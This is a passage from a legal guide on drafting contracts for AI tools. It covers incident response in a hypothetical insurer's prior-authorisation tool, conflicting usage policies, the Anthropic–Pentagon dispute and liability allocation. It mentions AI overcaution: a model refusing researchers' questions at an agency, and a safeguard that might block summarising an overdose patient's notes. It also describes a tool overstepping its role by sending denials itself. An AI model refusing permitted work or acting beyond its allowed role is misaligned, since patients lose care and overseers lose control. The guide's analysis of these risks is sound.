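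Preserving evidence can conflict with helping patients. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The insurer will want the fault corrected at once, and the supplier may too. The contract can require the supplier to copy the complete faulty configuration before changing anything. If copying takes more than an hour or two, the insurer can turn off adverse recommendations in the meantime.

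### What the supplier must explain

The first written account should give the facts the supplier knows so far. GSA's March draft has a serviceable list: the nature and scope of the incident, the data potentially affected, the steps already taken, the time needed to resolve it, and measures to prevent a repeat. The draft requires these only "to the extent known at the time", so an early notice with gaps does not breach the clause.

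The insurer needs to replace "data potentially affected" with the number of requests affected, a list of them, and an explanation of how the supplier identified them. If a supplier reports "approximately 300 requests" without explaining how it identified them, the insurer can't tell whether the true number is 300 or 900.

> Within 30 days of the first notice, the supplier must explain in writing what changed, why its tests did not detect the fault, and what it has done to detect similar faults. The customer must explain why its reviewers did not correct the affected recommendations.

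Drafters can easily forget to ask for the customer's explanation. By day 9, clinicians had decided 240 of the 300 faulty cases and corrected only 30 of those 240, or 12.5 percent. If they relied on the tool's list of treatments instead of opening the notes, correcting the model would not change that, and they could miss the next fault the same way.

If the fault lies in the developer's model, the supplier may be able to say little about the cause. It can still describe the tests it ran before switching versions, such as whether they included scanned forms. According to Letson and colleagues, the June GSA draft similarly required change notices to include how the contractor had evaluated the change and what remediation or rollback was available.

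Both parties' lawyers will worry that a frank explanation counts as an admission of fault. The contract can provide that giving notice or help is not such an admission, and that neither party may use the other's apology against it. But it should not make the facts themselves secret or unusable, because a supplier's list of affected requests may be the only evidence a patient has that the tool misread her file.

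### Stopping the tool and starting it again

The insurer already has separate switches for approvals and adverse recommendations, and the medical director may use either. The GSA texts differ on how much justification a customer needs to suspend use. The June draft allowed the government to suspend use until the contractor had dealt with performance issues, so a contractor could argue that there were none. FedScoop reports that the final clause lets the government suspend use of the LLM "at any time". The insurer should ask for the broader right, because on day 9 it has three odd files and no proof.

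A supplier may object that a customer could use this right to escape a contract it regrets. One answer is to separate the right to suspend the tool from the right to stop paying for it. The insurer could suspend the tool for any reason, owe no fee for the first 30 days, and owe the normal fee after that unless the tool turned out to be at fault.

The supplier also needs some power to stop its own tool. If its engineers discover the fault at midnight, they should be able to turn off adverse recommendations without waiting to reach anyone at the insurer. Turning off approvals would send 15,000 more requests a month to eight clinicians who have no time for them, so the supplier should need the medical director's agreement for that unless the approvals are dangerous.

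> Adverse recommendations may resume only after the tool passes a test on at least 500 past requests, including those in the incident, and the medical director agrees in writing.

The test set should include requests unlike the ones that failed, since a fix for scanned forms may cause errors elsewhere. The medical director should decide whether to restart the tool because the supplier, which earns nothing while the tool is off, has a motive to say the fault is fixed.

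The EU AI Act will require a deployer to suspend a high-risk system, and to inform the provider and the authority without undue delay, if the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

### Reopening patients' cases

Correcting the tool does not help the 210 patients who have already received a denial or reduction. If the insurer waited for appeals and 5 percent of these patients appealed, the rate Cigna expected among its own patients, it would hear from about ten.

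> Within five working days of receiving the list of affected requests, the customer must reopen every adverse decision on it, even if the patient has not appealed or asked. A clinician who did not make the first decision must decide each request again without a recommendation from the tool.

At 12 minutes each, 210 files take 42 hours, which eight clinicians can fit into a week with some overtime. The insurer should begin with patients whose treatment is already scheduled. If a patient's operation was due on day 15, someone needs to call her surgeon as soon as the insurer approves it, because the hospital may otherwise give her place to someone else.

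The letter to each patient should state that the first decision relied on a faulty recommendation, give the new decision, and tell her how to claim if she has paid for the treatment herself or become sicker while waiting. If the second clinician also refuses, the letter should give her a new 180 days to appeal. She may have dropped an appeal because of the first letter, so holding her to the original deadline would be unfair.

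A list of denials would miss some affected people. The 30 patients whose clinicians overruled the tool were approved, possibly after a delay. The 60 whose requests were waiting on day 9 now go to clinicians without a recommendation, and should move to the front of the queue. Others may have withdrawn their requests after a doctor told them the insurer was likely to refuse. The supplier's list should cover every request the fault affected, whatever the outcome.

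If the supplier gave other insurers the same model version, they probably have the fault too. The contract should require the supplier to warn all its customers within the same 24 hours. The supplier can do this without naming the insurer or disclosing patient details. The insurer would benefit from the same promise if another customer noticed a fault first.

Reopening decisions works less well outside healthcare. An employer whose screening software wrongly rejected 300 applicants may already have filled the jobs, and could then offer those applicants only a fresh assessment for the next vacancy. A clause for hiring might therefore require the employer to delay final offers for a short period after any change to the software.

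### Helping with regulators

The insurer may have to answer questions from its state regulator about a tool whose workings only the supplier understands. The supplier may also have duties, such as filing a report under Article 73 if it sells a high-risk system in Europe.

> If the customer promptly passes on a regulator's request, the supplier must give the customer the information it needs to respond at least one working day before the customer's deadline. Each party may speak to any regulator directly and, where the law allows, must send the other a copy of what it submits.

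Without a rule that ties the supplier's response time to the regulator's deadline, a customer with three days to reply could have a supplier that has promised an answer within five. If the parties exchange copies of their reports, neither will first learn the other's version of events from the press. But the contract must not require one party to approve the other's report, because a regulator might see that as obstruction and a supplier might use it to soften the account of its own mistake.

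If each authority requires its own form, the people who understand the incident spend their time copying the same information from one form to another. The final GSA clause partly solves this for systems with a federal security authorisation. According to Mondaq, a report made under other federal cybersecurity rules also satisfies the clause if it contains substantially the same information and the contractor sends it to the contracting officer at the same time. The insurer and its supplier can agree on one factual record, with numbers and times, and both prepare their reports from it.

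### Who pays for the help

Disputes about cost can delay an investigation even when the sums are small compared with the harm. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. Article 30 requires their contracts with technology suppliers to oblige the supplier to help when an ICT incident related to its service occurs, either at no additional cost or at a cost fixed in advance, so the supplier can't start negotiating its rates during an emergency.

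A European insurer that buys a tool like this one would need to write its own incident definition and deadlines, even though DORA covers it. "ICT incident" may suggest a security failure, and a supplier could claim that a bad model update in a working system does not count. The article also doesn't specify how much help the supplier owes. For services that support critical or important functions, it requires the contract to set out notice periods and reporting duties but leaves the numbers to the parties.

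The Californian insurer can use the same principle. The supplier would help free of charge if the tool, its configuration or a model update contributed to the incident, and at an agreed hourly rate if the insurer alone caused it, for example by entering a coverage rule wrongly. Nobody will know the cause at the start, so the contract should require the supplier to help first and send any bill afterwards. The EU model clauses take this approach to audits, where a dispute about the fee never entitles the supplier to suspend its obligations.

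The parties also need to agree on who pays for the clinicians' extra hours. The insurer pays $20,000 a month for 125 hours of reviewing, or $160 an hour. At that rate, reopening 210 files costs about $6,700, and rereading all 1,800 would cost $57,600. If the supplier pays for the rereading that its update makes necessary, it has a strong reason to keep the old model version and produce an accurate list of the affected files. Compensation for patients and for the insurer's other losses is a separate question of liability.

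### What either party may publish

Confidentiality clauses can forbid an insurer to reveal how its supplier's product performed, and a cautious lawyer may read that as a ban on telling patients why it is reopening their cases. The incident clause should remove any doubt:

> Nothing in this contract prevents either party from informing affected people, their doctors, a regulator or a court about an incident. After giving the other party five working days to comment, either party may publish the dates, the number of people affected, the general cause and the corrections made. Neither party may publish patients' details or an unrepaired weakness that an attacker could use.

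Suppliers have a legitimate interest in the last sentence, and OpenAI's practice reflects a similar concern. On 16 September, six days after its email to Services Australia, the company published a framework for reporting when its models misbehave, along with six reports. The Medicare incident was apparently not among them. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI puts cases affecting a third party on a "Slow Track" and intends to publish an initial notice "as soon as possible". Waiting is defensible while a weakness remains open, but "as soon as possible" sets no date, so a contract should set one, for example 30 days after the repair.

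The EU model clauses give a public buyer the right to publish an audit's conclusions, including how far the supplier complied. They contain no right to publish an account of an incident, so a city that wants to publish one might have to order an audit first. Residents have a strong claim to know how their city makes decisions about them, so a public buyer should add an express right to publish incident accounts.

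### The insurer's incident, day by day

The timeline below assumes that the insurer and its supplier signed the clauses above but the automatic alert failed, so everything depended on the clinician.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The supplier installs the new model version and keeps the old one available |
| 3 | The alert should fire, with about 100 wrong recommendations made. It doesn't |
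| 9 | The clinician reports the third odd file. The medical director turns off adverse recommendations and telephones the supplier. Both parties stop routine deletion, and the supplier copies the faulty configuration |
| 10 | The supplier has contacted the developer and warned its other customers |
| 12 | The supplier sends its written account and the list of affected requests |
| 19 | The insurer has decided all 210 denials and reductions again, starting with patients who had treatment dates |
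| 24 | An Article 73 report would be due by now if the Act applied and the harm was serious. After a death it would have been due on day 19 |
| 39 | Both parties have delivered their explanations of the cause |
| 60 | The supplier could normally retire the old model version, but must keep it while the incident remains open |
| 99 | Under a 90-day retention rule, the parties could delete the logs |
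| 192 | The last patient to receive a faulty denial reaches the end of her original period for appeal |

The list on day 12 is the step most likely to slip, because the supplier has three days to restore an old model version and run 6,000 requests through it, which it may never have done before. The insurer should ask for a rehearsal before launch and once a year afterwards. In each rehearsal, the insurer would phone the named contact on a Saturday and ask for every request that a particular version handled in a particular week.

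## Settling whose limits prevail

The insurer can rehearse with its supplier, but the developer has not signed their contract and has its own usage policy. The supplier also has standard terms. Eventually, two of these documents will set different limits on the same use of the tool.

### When the documents disagree

An order of precedence ranks the documents in one contract, so it binds only the parties to that contract. Suppose the decision schedule lets the tool approve requests by itself, the developer changes its policy to forbid this, and the insurer's contract with its supplier ranks the schedule first. The schedule would prevail between the insurer and the supplier, but the developer could still cut off the supplier's access. Anthropic's usage policy lets the company throttle, suspend or terminate access if it suspects a violation, and it covers people who use Claude inside another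 company's product. If the supplier runs all its customers through one account, one insurer's misuse could interrupt the tool for the others, so the insurer should ask for a separate account.

A precedence clause also applies only where terms conflict, and lawyers can dispute whether they do. The schedule may put full approvals at Decide while the supplier's standard terms require the customer to review all outputs. The supplier can argue that there is no conflict, because an insurer that reviews every approval complies with both. A sentence stating that the schedule contains all the review the contract requires would prevent that argument.

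Sometimes each document includes a clause ranking itself first. Online terms can provide that they override other agreements and that anyone who keeps using the service accepts the latest version. The signed contract should therefore prevail over any online terms, whenever the supplier publishes them, and employees should not be able to amend the contract by clicking "I agree" on an update.

Ranking documents is a poor way to settle limits on the AI in any case, because the insurer wants the more protective limit wherever it appears:

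> If two documents set different limits on what the AI may do, the lower level of permission applies. Duties to review a recommendation, or to tell the patient about it, all apply, whichever document imposes them.

The schedule ranks the four levels from Decide down to No AI, so the parties can tell which of two levels is lower. A rule that "the stricter term prevails" would be less clear, because sending every approval to a clinician is stricter on the tool but makes patients wait longer.

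### Which terms need to go upstream

Flowing the whole contract down to the developer is likely to fail, since a large developer has little reason to accept a small supplier's terms. Most of the insurer's limits don't need to bind the developer. The developer doesn't set the status of a request or send letters to patients, so a ban on automatic denials has to bind only the companies that configure and run the workflow. The supplier does need the developer's promises on notice of model changes, access to old versions, the records its service returns and the treatment of patient data. The supplier should list which of these it has obtained so the insurer can decide whether to accept the gaps.

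GSA's March 2026 draft made the contractor responsible for its service providers, even those that were not parties to the contract, and required it to give 30 days' notice before adding a provider or materially changing a provider's role. A private customer could copy both terms. The first gives the customer someone to hold responsible, but a supplier that can't control the developer will either charge for the risk or accept an obligation it has no means of meeting.

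### Policies the developer can change alone

The insurer's 15,000 automatic approvals a month depend on the exemption for wholly favourable decisions in Anthropic's policy. If Anthropic withdrew the exemption in the second year of a three-year contract, clinicians would have to review those approvals as well. If each took the same 12 minutes as an adverse case, the insurer would need 24 more clinicians, costing $480,000 a month. Anthropic gave five weeks' notice of its November 2026 policy, and similar notice of this change would leave the insurer little time to hire them.

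The developer is entitled to make such changes, and some of them protect patients. The contract has to settle what happens next:

> The supplier confirms that its agreement with the developer allows every use in the schedule. The supplier must tell the customer of any change to the developer's policy within two working days of learning of it. If the change would prohibit a listed use, the supplier must obtain a written exception or move the tool to another model that passes the agreed tests. If it does neither before the change takes effect, the customer may end the contract without a fee.

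The confirmation in the clause covers only the position at signing, so it doesn't require suppliers to predict a developer's policy three years ahead, which they can reasonably say they can't do. A larger supplier may be able to get the developer to keep one version of the policy for the whole term, or to promise six months' notice of changes. The insurer should ask whether its supplier has done so.

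Some limits are built into the software and not written in any document. Anthropic's products include safeguards that may block an output in real time, and the company notes that a block does not by itself mean the user broke the policy. A safeguard meant for other situations might stop the tool from summarising the notes of a patient who took an overdose. The schedule should require that any request the tool refuses to process goes to a clinician, without pausing the deadline.

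### Lawful at signing or lawful later

A contract that permits "any lawful use" doesn't specify whether the law at signing or at the time of use applies. The natural reading is the law at the time of use, so the permission changes whenever the legislature adds or repeals a restriction. If California repealed SB 1120, an insurer with such a contract could let the tool deny care by itself as soon as the repeal took effect, and the supplier would have no ground to object.

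References to legal duties should follow the law as amended, but a limit the parties have chosen for themselves needs the opposite treatment:

> The limits in the schedule apply even if the law later allows more. A later law that is stricter than the schedule applies from the day it takes effect. Only a dated amendment signed by both parties may loosen a limit.

Together with the rule on levels of permission, this fixes the insurer's limits for the contract's term. The developer, the supplier and the legislature can each tighten the limits, but none can loosen them alone.

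The word "lawful" also leaves open who decides whether a use is lawful. A customer's own lawyers will usually judge first, and a supplier that cannot see the use cannot check their judgment. The US government and Anthropic disputed this question in 2026.

### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into its work.

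The Department used Anthropic's model through partner companies' platforms, under a different version of Anthropic's ordinary usage policy. This version allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both limits existed only in the written terms, because Anthropic could not see what the Department asked the model, and could not change the model or shut it down once it was in place.

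In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, an AI platform run by the Department. The Department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the Department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Department contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

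Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, the Department would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts. Hegseth warned that the Department might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

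Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Department to designate the company and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it, including work unrelated to defence. The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him "I think we are very close here" about the latest draft contract.

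### Who should set the limits

The government argues that elected officials and the law should decide how the armed forces act. Voters can remove a president and Congress can pass a statute, but neither can easily correct a company's terms of service. If several vendors each wrote their own restrictions, a commander also could not be sure which tools would work in an emergency, and a refusal during an operation could cost lives. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company is free to criticise the government or decline its business, but that one that supplies a critical system and reserves control over lawful uses leaves the military uncertain of what it has bought.

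The Department also denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). The Department could still have had a reason to refuse the limits, because someone must decide what a written limit covers. A ship's defence system that fires on incoming drones faster than a sailor can react might count as lethal autonomous warfare, and an official could reasonably want to avoid arguing the point with a software company.

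As an example of that fear, Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had told the Department in December that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. An exception that depends on reaching a vendor by telephone is still a bad term for a customer with urgent work. The parties can define the exceptions in advance, or name a person who must answer within a fixed time and specify what happens if nobody does.

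Anthropic considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and a maker's knowledge of how its product fails is a good reason to listen to it. Anthropic also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. For instance, US agencies have bought location records from data brokers instead of seeking warrants. Software that could combine such records for millions of people would change the significance of these purchases, even if each step were lawful. Amodei accepted that the Department makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another vendor.

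These arguments call for different clauses. A limit based on unreliability should end when the system passes agreed tests, and the contract could set those tests and a date for reviewing them. A limit based on gaps in the law does not depend on how good the model is, so it should last for the contract's term unless the parties amend it. Treating both as permanent red lines made the reliability limit look more like a moral veto than necessary.

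The government's argument is a strong reason for it to buy from someone else, which Anthropic never disputed, but a much weaker reason to forbid a defence contractor to use Claude in its payroll department.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Department had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also accepted that the Department may choose any vendor it likes.

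The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority did not reject the Californian ruling but distinguished it, because the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) is worded more broadly than the statute Judge Lin had applied.

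| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | FASCSA, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Bad motive | Required | Not required |
| Why the Department acted | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| Lack of a prior hearing | Violated the Fifth Amendment | Excused because of urgency |
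| Result | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation remains in force |

The courts also read the same incidents differently. The majority in Washington relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Judge Lin had found that the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had fixed the problem. She also found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Department before it acted that he did not object to the operation. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought FASCSA also requires malicious intent.

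The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), asks how far the majority's reasoning would extend. If the mere ability to manipulate a service is enough, a cloud company that threatens to cut off a customer for unpaid bills might be a supply-chain risk. The majority could answer that courts should defer to the government on national security, and the war with Iran began within days of the dispute. But the ruling means that a developer's limits can become grounds for excluding it from American defence work.

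On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (2026)). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026)). Full courts rarely grant such requests, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer and Samuel Morse both think this one has a better chance than most. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive.

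The dispute has affected companies that took no part in it. One Anthropic partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its Food and Drug Administration work. If the hypothetical insurer also handled claims for the military, a contracting officer could direct it to stop using a Claude-based tool on that work. Depending on the case, the direction might also cover the insurer's other business. The duty to move to another model should therefore cover government orders as well as policy changes, and the supplier should test a second model before it needs one.

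### OpenAI's agreement with the Department

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. According to the extracts and commentary OpenAI published, the Department may use its models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. The extracts also bar unconstrained monitoring of Americans' private information, with reference to existing surveillance law. OpenAI said it would keep the models in the cloud, run its own safety filters and involve security-cleared staff.

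Critics objected that these limits restate rules the Department already had to follow. Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" in a memorandum to his staff, which the press later published. He was a competitor who had just lost the customer, so his view should be discounted somewhat, but the contract's wording supports the objection. The weapons clause requires human control of a particular weapon only if law or policy does, and the Department writes much of that policy itself.

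OpenAI's partial answer was that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, so the Department could not widen its permission by rewriting its own weapons policy. That would make the clause stronger than a plain promise to obey the law. OpenAI's filters and cloud restriction also work even if the parties disagree about what the contract means, whereas Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its limits.

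A few days later OpenAI added wording against the intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought commercially. This goes beyond existing law, under which agencies have been able to buy such data without a warrant. The word "intentional" could still allow a system to collect information about Americans while looking for someone else.

A drafter can test a limit by asking what deleting it would allow the customer to do. "The tool must not deny care where California law requires a clinician to decide" fails the test, since the insurer would have to comply with that law anyway. "The tool must not deny care" passes because it also protects patients in states without such a law.

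### GSA's ban on refusals

The same argument reached civilian agencies through GSA's draft clause of March 2026, which gave the government a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The clause barred the system from refusing to produce an output or carry out an analysis because of the contractor's or developer's "discretionary policies". It also overrode any conflicting policy or commercial agreement of either company.

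The draft did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. Anthropic's commercial product has three layers of protection: the model's training, real-time safeguards and the usage policy. The draft would have overridden the usage policy and probably the safeguards, while refusals learned in training could have stayed. But developers train their models partly to follow their policies, so a contractor and an agency could easily have disagreed about whether a refusal came from training or from the usage policy.

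A contractor that resold someone else's model would have promised to follow the developer's policy, then promised the government that the policy didn't apply. It could have kept both promises only if the developer agreed to an exception.

The ban could also have hurt people outside defence. Suppose an agency used AI to recommend ending someone's housing assistance. A developer's rule that a qualified person must review such recommendations is arguably a discretionary policy, so under the March text the agency could have ignored it unless a law required the review. An agency that wanted the safeguard could have kept it by agreeing with its contractor to revise the licence for a particular order, but the person losing the assistance would have had no say.

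GSA's narrower June revision would have suited resellers better because its companion clauses for each role would have given a developer its own duties, but GSA dropped the roles from the final text. A contractor should check whether the version it is signing includes the licence and the ban on refusals and, if it does, get the developer's written consent before signing.

### Terms made for governments

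Both developers now allow separate terms with governments. Anthropic's usage policy permits contracts that tailor the restrictions to a governmental customer's public mission and legal powers, provided Anthropic judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate to mitigate the harms the policy addresses. Such a contract matters most to defence customers, because the ordinary policy prohibits software for targeting weapons, managing battlefields and tracking people without their consent. OpenAI requires its own review and approval for national security and intelligence uses.

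Tailored terms do not resolve the disagreement with the Pentagon, since the developer still decides what it will allow. But they move that decision to the start, when the customer can still choose another vendor. An agency's terms should list the permitted uses, guarantee them for the full contract even if the published policy changes, and include a procedure for exceptions, which the Department and Anthropic lacked.

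The terms must also cover every company in the chain. If a state health agency buys a tool through a reseller and only the agency has an exception from the developer, the reseller is still bound by the standard policy and could lose its access for allowing what the agency is entitled to do. Anthropic's provision covers only governmental customers, so a private insurer has to rely on its own schedule and whatever terms its supplier has negotiated.

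## Allocating liability when a limit is broken

Once the parties have settled which limit applies, they still have to agree what happens when one of them breaks it. Suppose the insurer pays its supplier $5 a request, or $1.2 million a year. Most wrong denials would cost the insurer little to reverse, but a single patient whose cancer treatment starts too late could claim more than the annual fee.

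### Remedies in order of severity

Suspension comes first because it stops the harm while people argue about the cause. The insurer already has this right under its incident clause. Suspension does not compensate anyone. Using it shouldn't count as an accusation against the supplier.

A cure period gives the party in breach a fixed time to correct the breach before the other party may end the contract. Thirty days is reasonable for a fault that can wait, such as a late monthly report, but not for a tool that denies care on its own, unless its adverse recommendations stay off until the correction passes the agreed tests. A party that repeats the breach shouldn't get a second cure period.

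A price reduction suits a tool that is safe but worse than promised. Suppose it fully approves only 13,000 requests a month instead of 15,000 and passes the other 2,000 to clinicians. The insurer then needs 400 extra hours of review, which cost $64,000. A credit of 10 percent of the monthly fee would return $10,000. If the contract makes credits the "sole remedy", the insurer pays the remaining $54,000 itself.

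Termination is for breaches that are serious, repeated or deliberate. An insurer that ended the contract overnight would not have enough clinicians to do the tool's work. It therefore needs a right to stop only the tool's adverse recommendations and keep its approvals running for perhaps six months while it looks for a replacement.

An indemnity is a promise to bear the other party's losses from a specified event, usually a claim by an outsider. If a patient sued the insurer over a denial the tool issued, an indemnity from the supplier would cover the legal costs and any award. Traditional indemnities cover intellectual property claims, and Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) warns that they may not cover claims that an AI agent's decisions broke the law. An indemnity against claims leaves out costs that arise before anybody sues,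 such as the $6,700 for reopening 210 files, so the contract should list those separately.

A liability cap limits the total that one party can owe the other. If ten patients each won $150,000, the insurer would need to recover $1.5 million from its supplier, and a cap of one year's fees ($1.2 million) would leave it $300,000 short. Many contracts also exclude "indirect or consequential" losses, and a supplier could argue that the exclusion covers the whole $1.5 million.

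> Neither party's total liability may exceed 12 months' fees, with two exceptions. The limit is five times those fees for patients' claims and for the cost of reopening decisions, which the parties agree are direct losses. No limit applies to a deliberate breach of the decision schedule or to concealing an incident.

The higher limit, often called a supercap, would be $6 million here. A small supplier may not have that much, so the insurer should require it to carry insurance for the full amount and check whether the policy excludes AI claims.

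### What law firms say suppliers accept

Most public accounts of which terms suppliers will accept come from law firms, which sell advice on these contracts and so benefit if readers think the standard terms are inadequate. The firms rarely publish the deals behind their claims.

Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* reports that sophisticated buyers are asking for performance warranties and liability tied to outcomes. Suppliers are resisting some of this, though the firm sees the balance "slowly shifting" where AI performs critical tasks. The firm advises both buyers and suppliers, which makes its account a little more credible, but it gives no figures. Mayer Brown describes fee-based liability caps, with supercaps for certain losses, as familiar in integration deals. It adds that fees may be small compared with the harm an agent can do, neither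 party can model the risk well, and market standards have not yet developed.

The National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) gives customers more ambitious advice, recommending that they keep indemnities outside the cap. It also notes that a supplier may refuse to indemnify biased or inaccurate outputs, and suggests using the refusal to negotiate better error detection or human review. The insurer should be careful with that trade. Error detection by the supplier is worth having, but human review is work for the insurer's own staff, so the insurer would be accepting more cost for less protection.

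The article appears to be from the same series as Ward and Smith's *Contract Architecture*, so the two probably represent one firm's view. Ward and Smith also suggest a right to terminate the contract if the law later classes the system as high-risk, and step-in rights, which let the customer take over specified tasks if the supplier keeps failing.

The insurer will probably find it easier to obtain an indemnity against breaches of the decision schedule than one against every wrong recommendation. The supplier controls whether the tool can send a denial, but nobody can promise that a language model will always read the notes correctly.

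### The tool issues denials by itself

Suppose a Friday update restores a default setting, and by Monday the tool has sent denial letters to 40 patients whose requests had passed their deadlines.

The patients and the state regulator see the insurer as the one that denied the care. California's SB 1120 applies to insurers that work through another company, so the supplier's mistake is no defence. The insurer first switches off adverse recommendations, withdraws the letters and approves the requests, as the schedule would have done at the deadline. It then gives the supplier ten days to remove the default and prove by testing that it is gone. A second occurrence within a year would let the insurer end the contract.

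The indemnity covers the patients' claims and the insurer's costs. In some places it can't also cover a regulator's fine, because the law there doesn't allow companies to pass on penalties.

The supplier may reply that its release notes described the setting and that the insurer's administrator could have turned it off. That would be a fair reason to share the loss if the notes were clear and the insurer had time to act. The contract can avoid most of this argument by making the supplier liable whenever the tool issues an adverse decision, unless the supplier proves that the customer caused it. The supplier is better placed to prove what happened because it holds the configuration records.

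### The insurer switches off the review

Suppose the January backlog is growing and a manager has a programmer write a script that logs in under a clinician's name and confirms every denial. The insurer has broken its own promise, so the supplier uses its power to turn off adverse recommendations. The insurer reopens every denial the script confirmed. It also indemnifies the supplier against patients' claims and, if the developer suspends the supplier's account, covers any resulting losses.

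These remedies depend on somebody complaining, and neither party may want to. Without reviewers, the insurer could save up to $160,000 a month, the cost of eight clinicians, and the supplier still collects its $100,000. The patients don't know that the reviewers are missing. A right to damages is also of little use here, because neither party to the contract has lost anything.

As a partial remedy, the contract can provide that the supplier loses the insurer's indemnity if the monthly figures it receives show reviews lasting a few seconds and it doesn't object within ten working days. The independent auditor should also be allowed to report to the regulator, and clinicians should be able to do so without risking their jobs.

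### A target leaves no time for review

Liability is hardest to allocate when both parties agreed to the terms that caused the breach. Suppose a pricing annex promises savings on the assumption that four clinicians will handle all 5,000 adverse recommendations, and pays the supplier a bonus for each month they do. This staffing allows 6 minutes a case, but the review clause requires 12. The clinicians fall behind and start confirming every recommendation.

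Bonuses of this kind are a recognised way to price AI projects. Mayer Brown gives the example of a company that gains $100 a month from each second it cuts from a process and pays its integrator $50 of that. Such a bonus is sensible for invoice processing, but in prior authorisation it would pay the supplier for hurrying the people who are supposed to check its tool.

Mayer Brown's general principle is that responsibility should follow control. The insurer controls staffing, so it should bear the larger share of the cost of reopening the denials. The supplier agreed to the target and profited from it, so it should return the bonuses and bear some of the cost too. A correction period for the software would achieve nothing, since the target is what has to change:

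> No target for speed, volume or savings excuses a shorter review. If reviewers cannot meet a target at the agreed time per case, the target falls to what they can do in that time, and neither party owes a penalty or earns a bonus as a result.

### Blaming the clinician

Without that clause, both companies might find it convenient to blame the clinicians, whose names are on the denials and whose licences a medical board can suspend.

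In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator nearest to a failure in a complex automated system can absorb the blame for it, even if they had little power to prevent it. This protects the technology and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it was shut, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the public blame still fell on the operators.

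Review clauses are open to the same objection, because they let the supplier say it only made a recommendation and let the insurer say a qualified professional made the decision. The better the contract records the clinician's responsibility, the easier both arguments are to make.

Vague duties are worse for the clinician than specific ones. If the contract says only that "a clinician makes the final decision", she is responsible for whatever happens, however heavy her workload. If it guarantees her 12 minutes a case, no more than 35 cases a day and the power to approve without permission, she can point to any of those terms that her employer broke. Section 2802 of California's Labor Code also generally requires employers to cover losses that employees incur in doing their jobs, but that can't restore a suspended licence.

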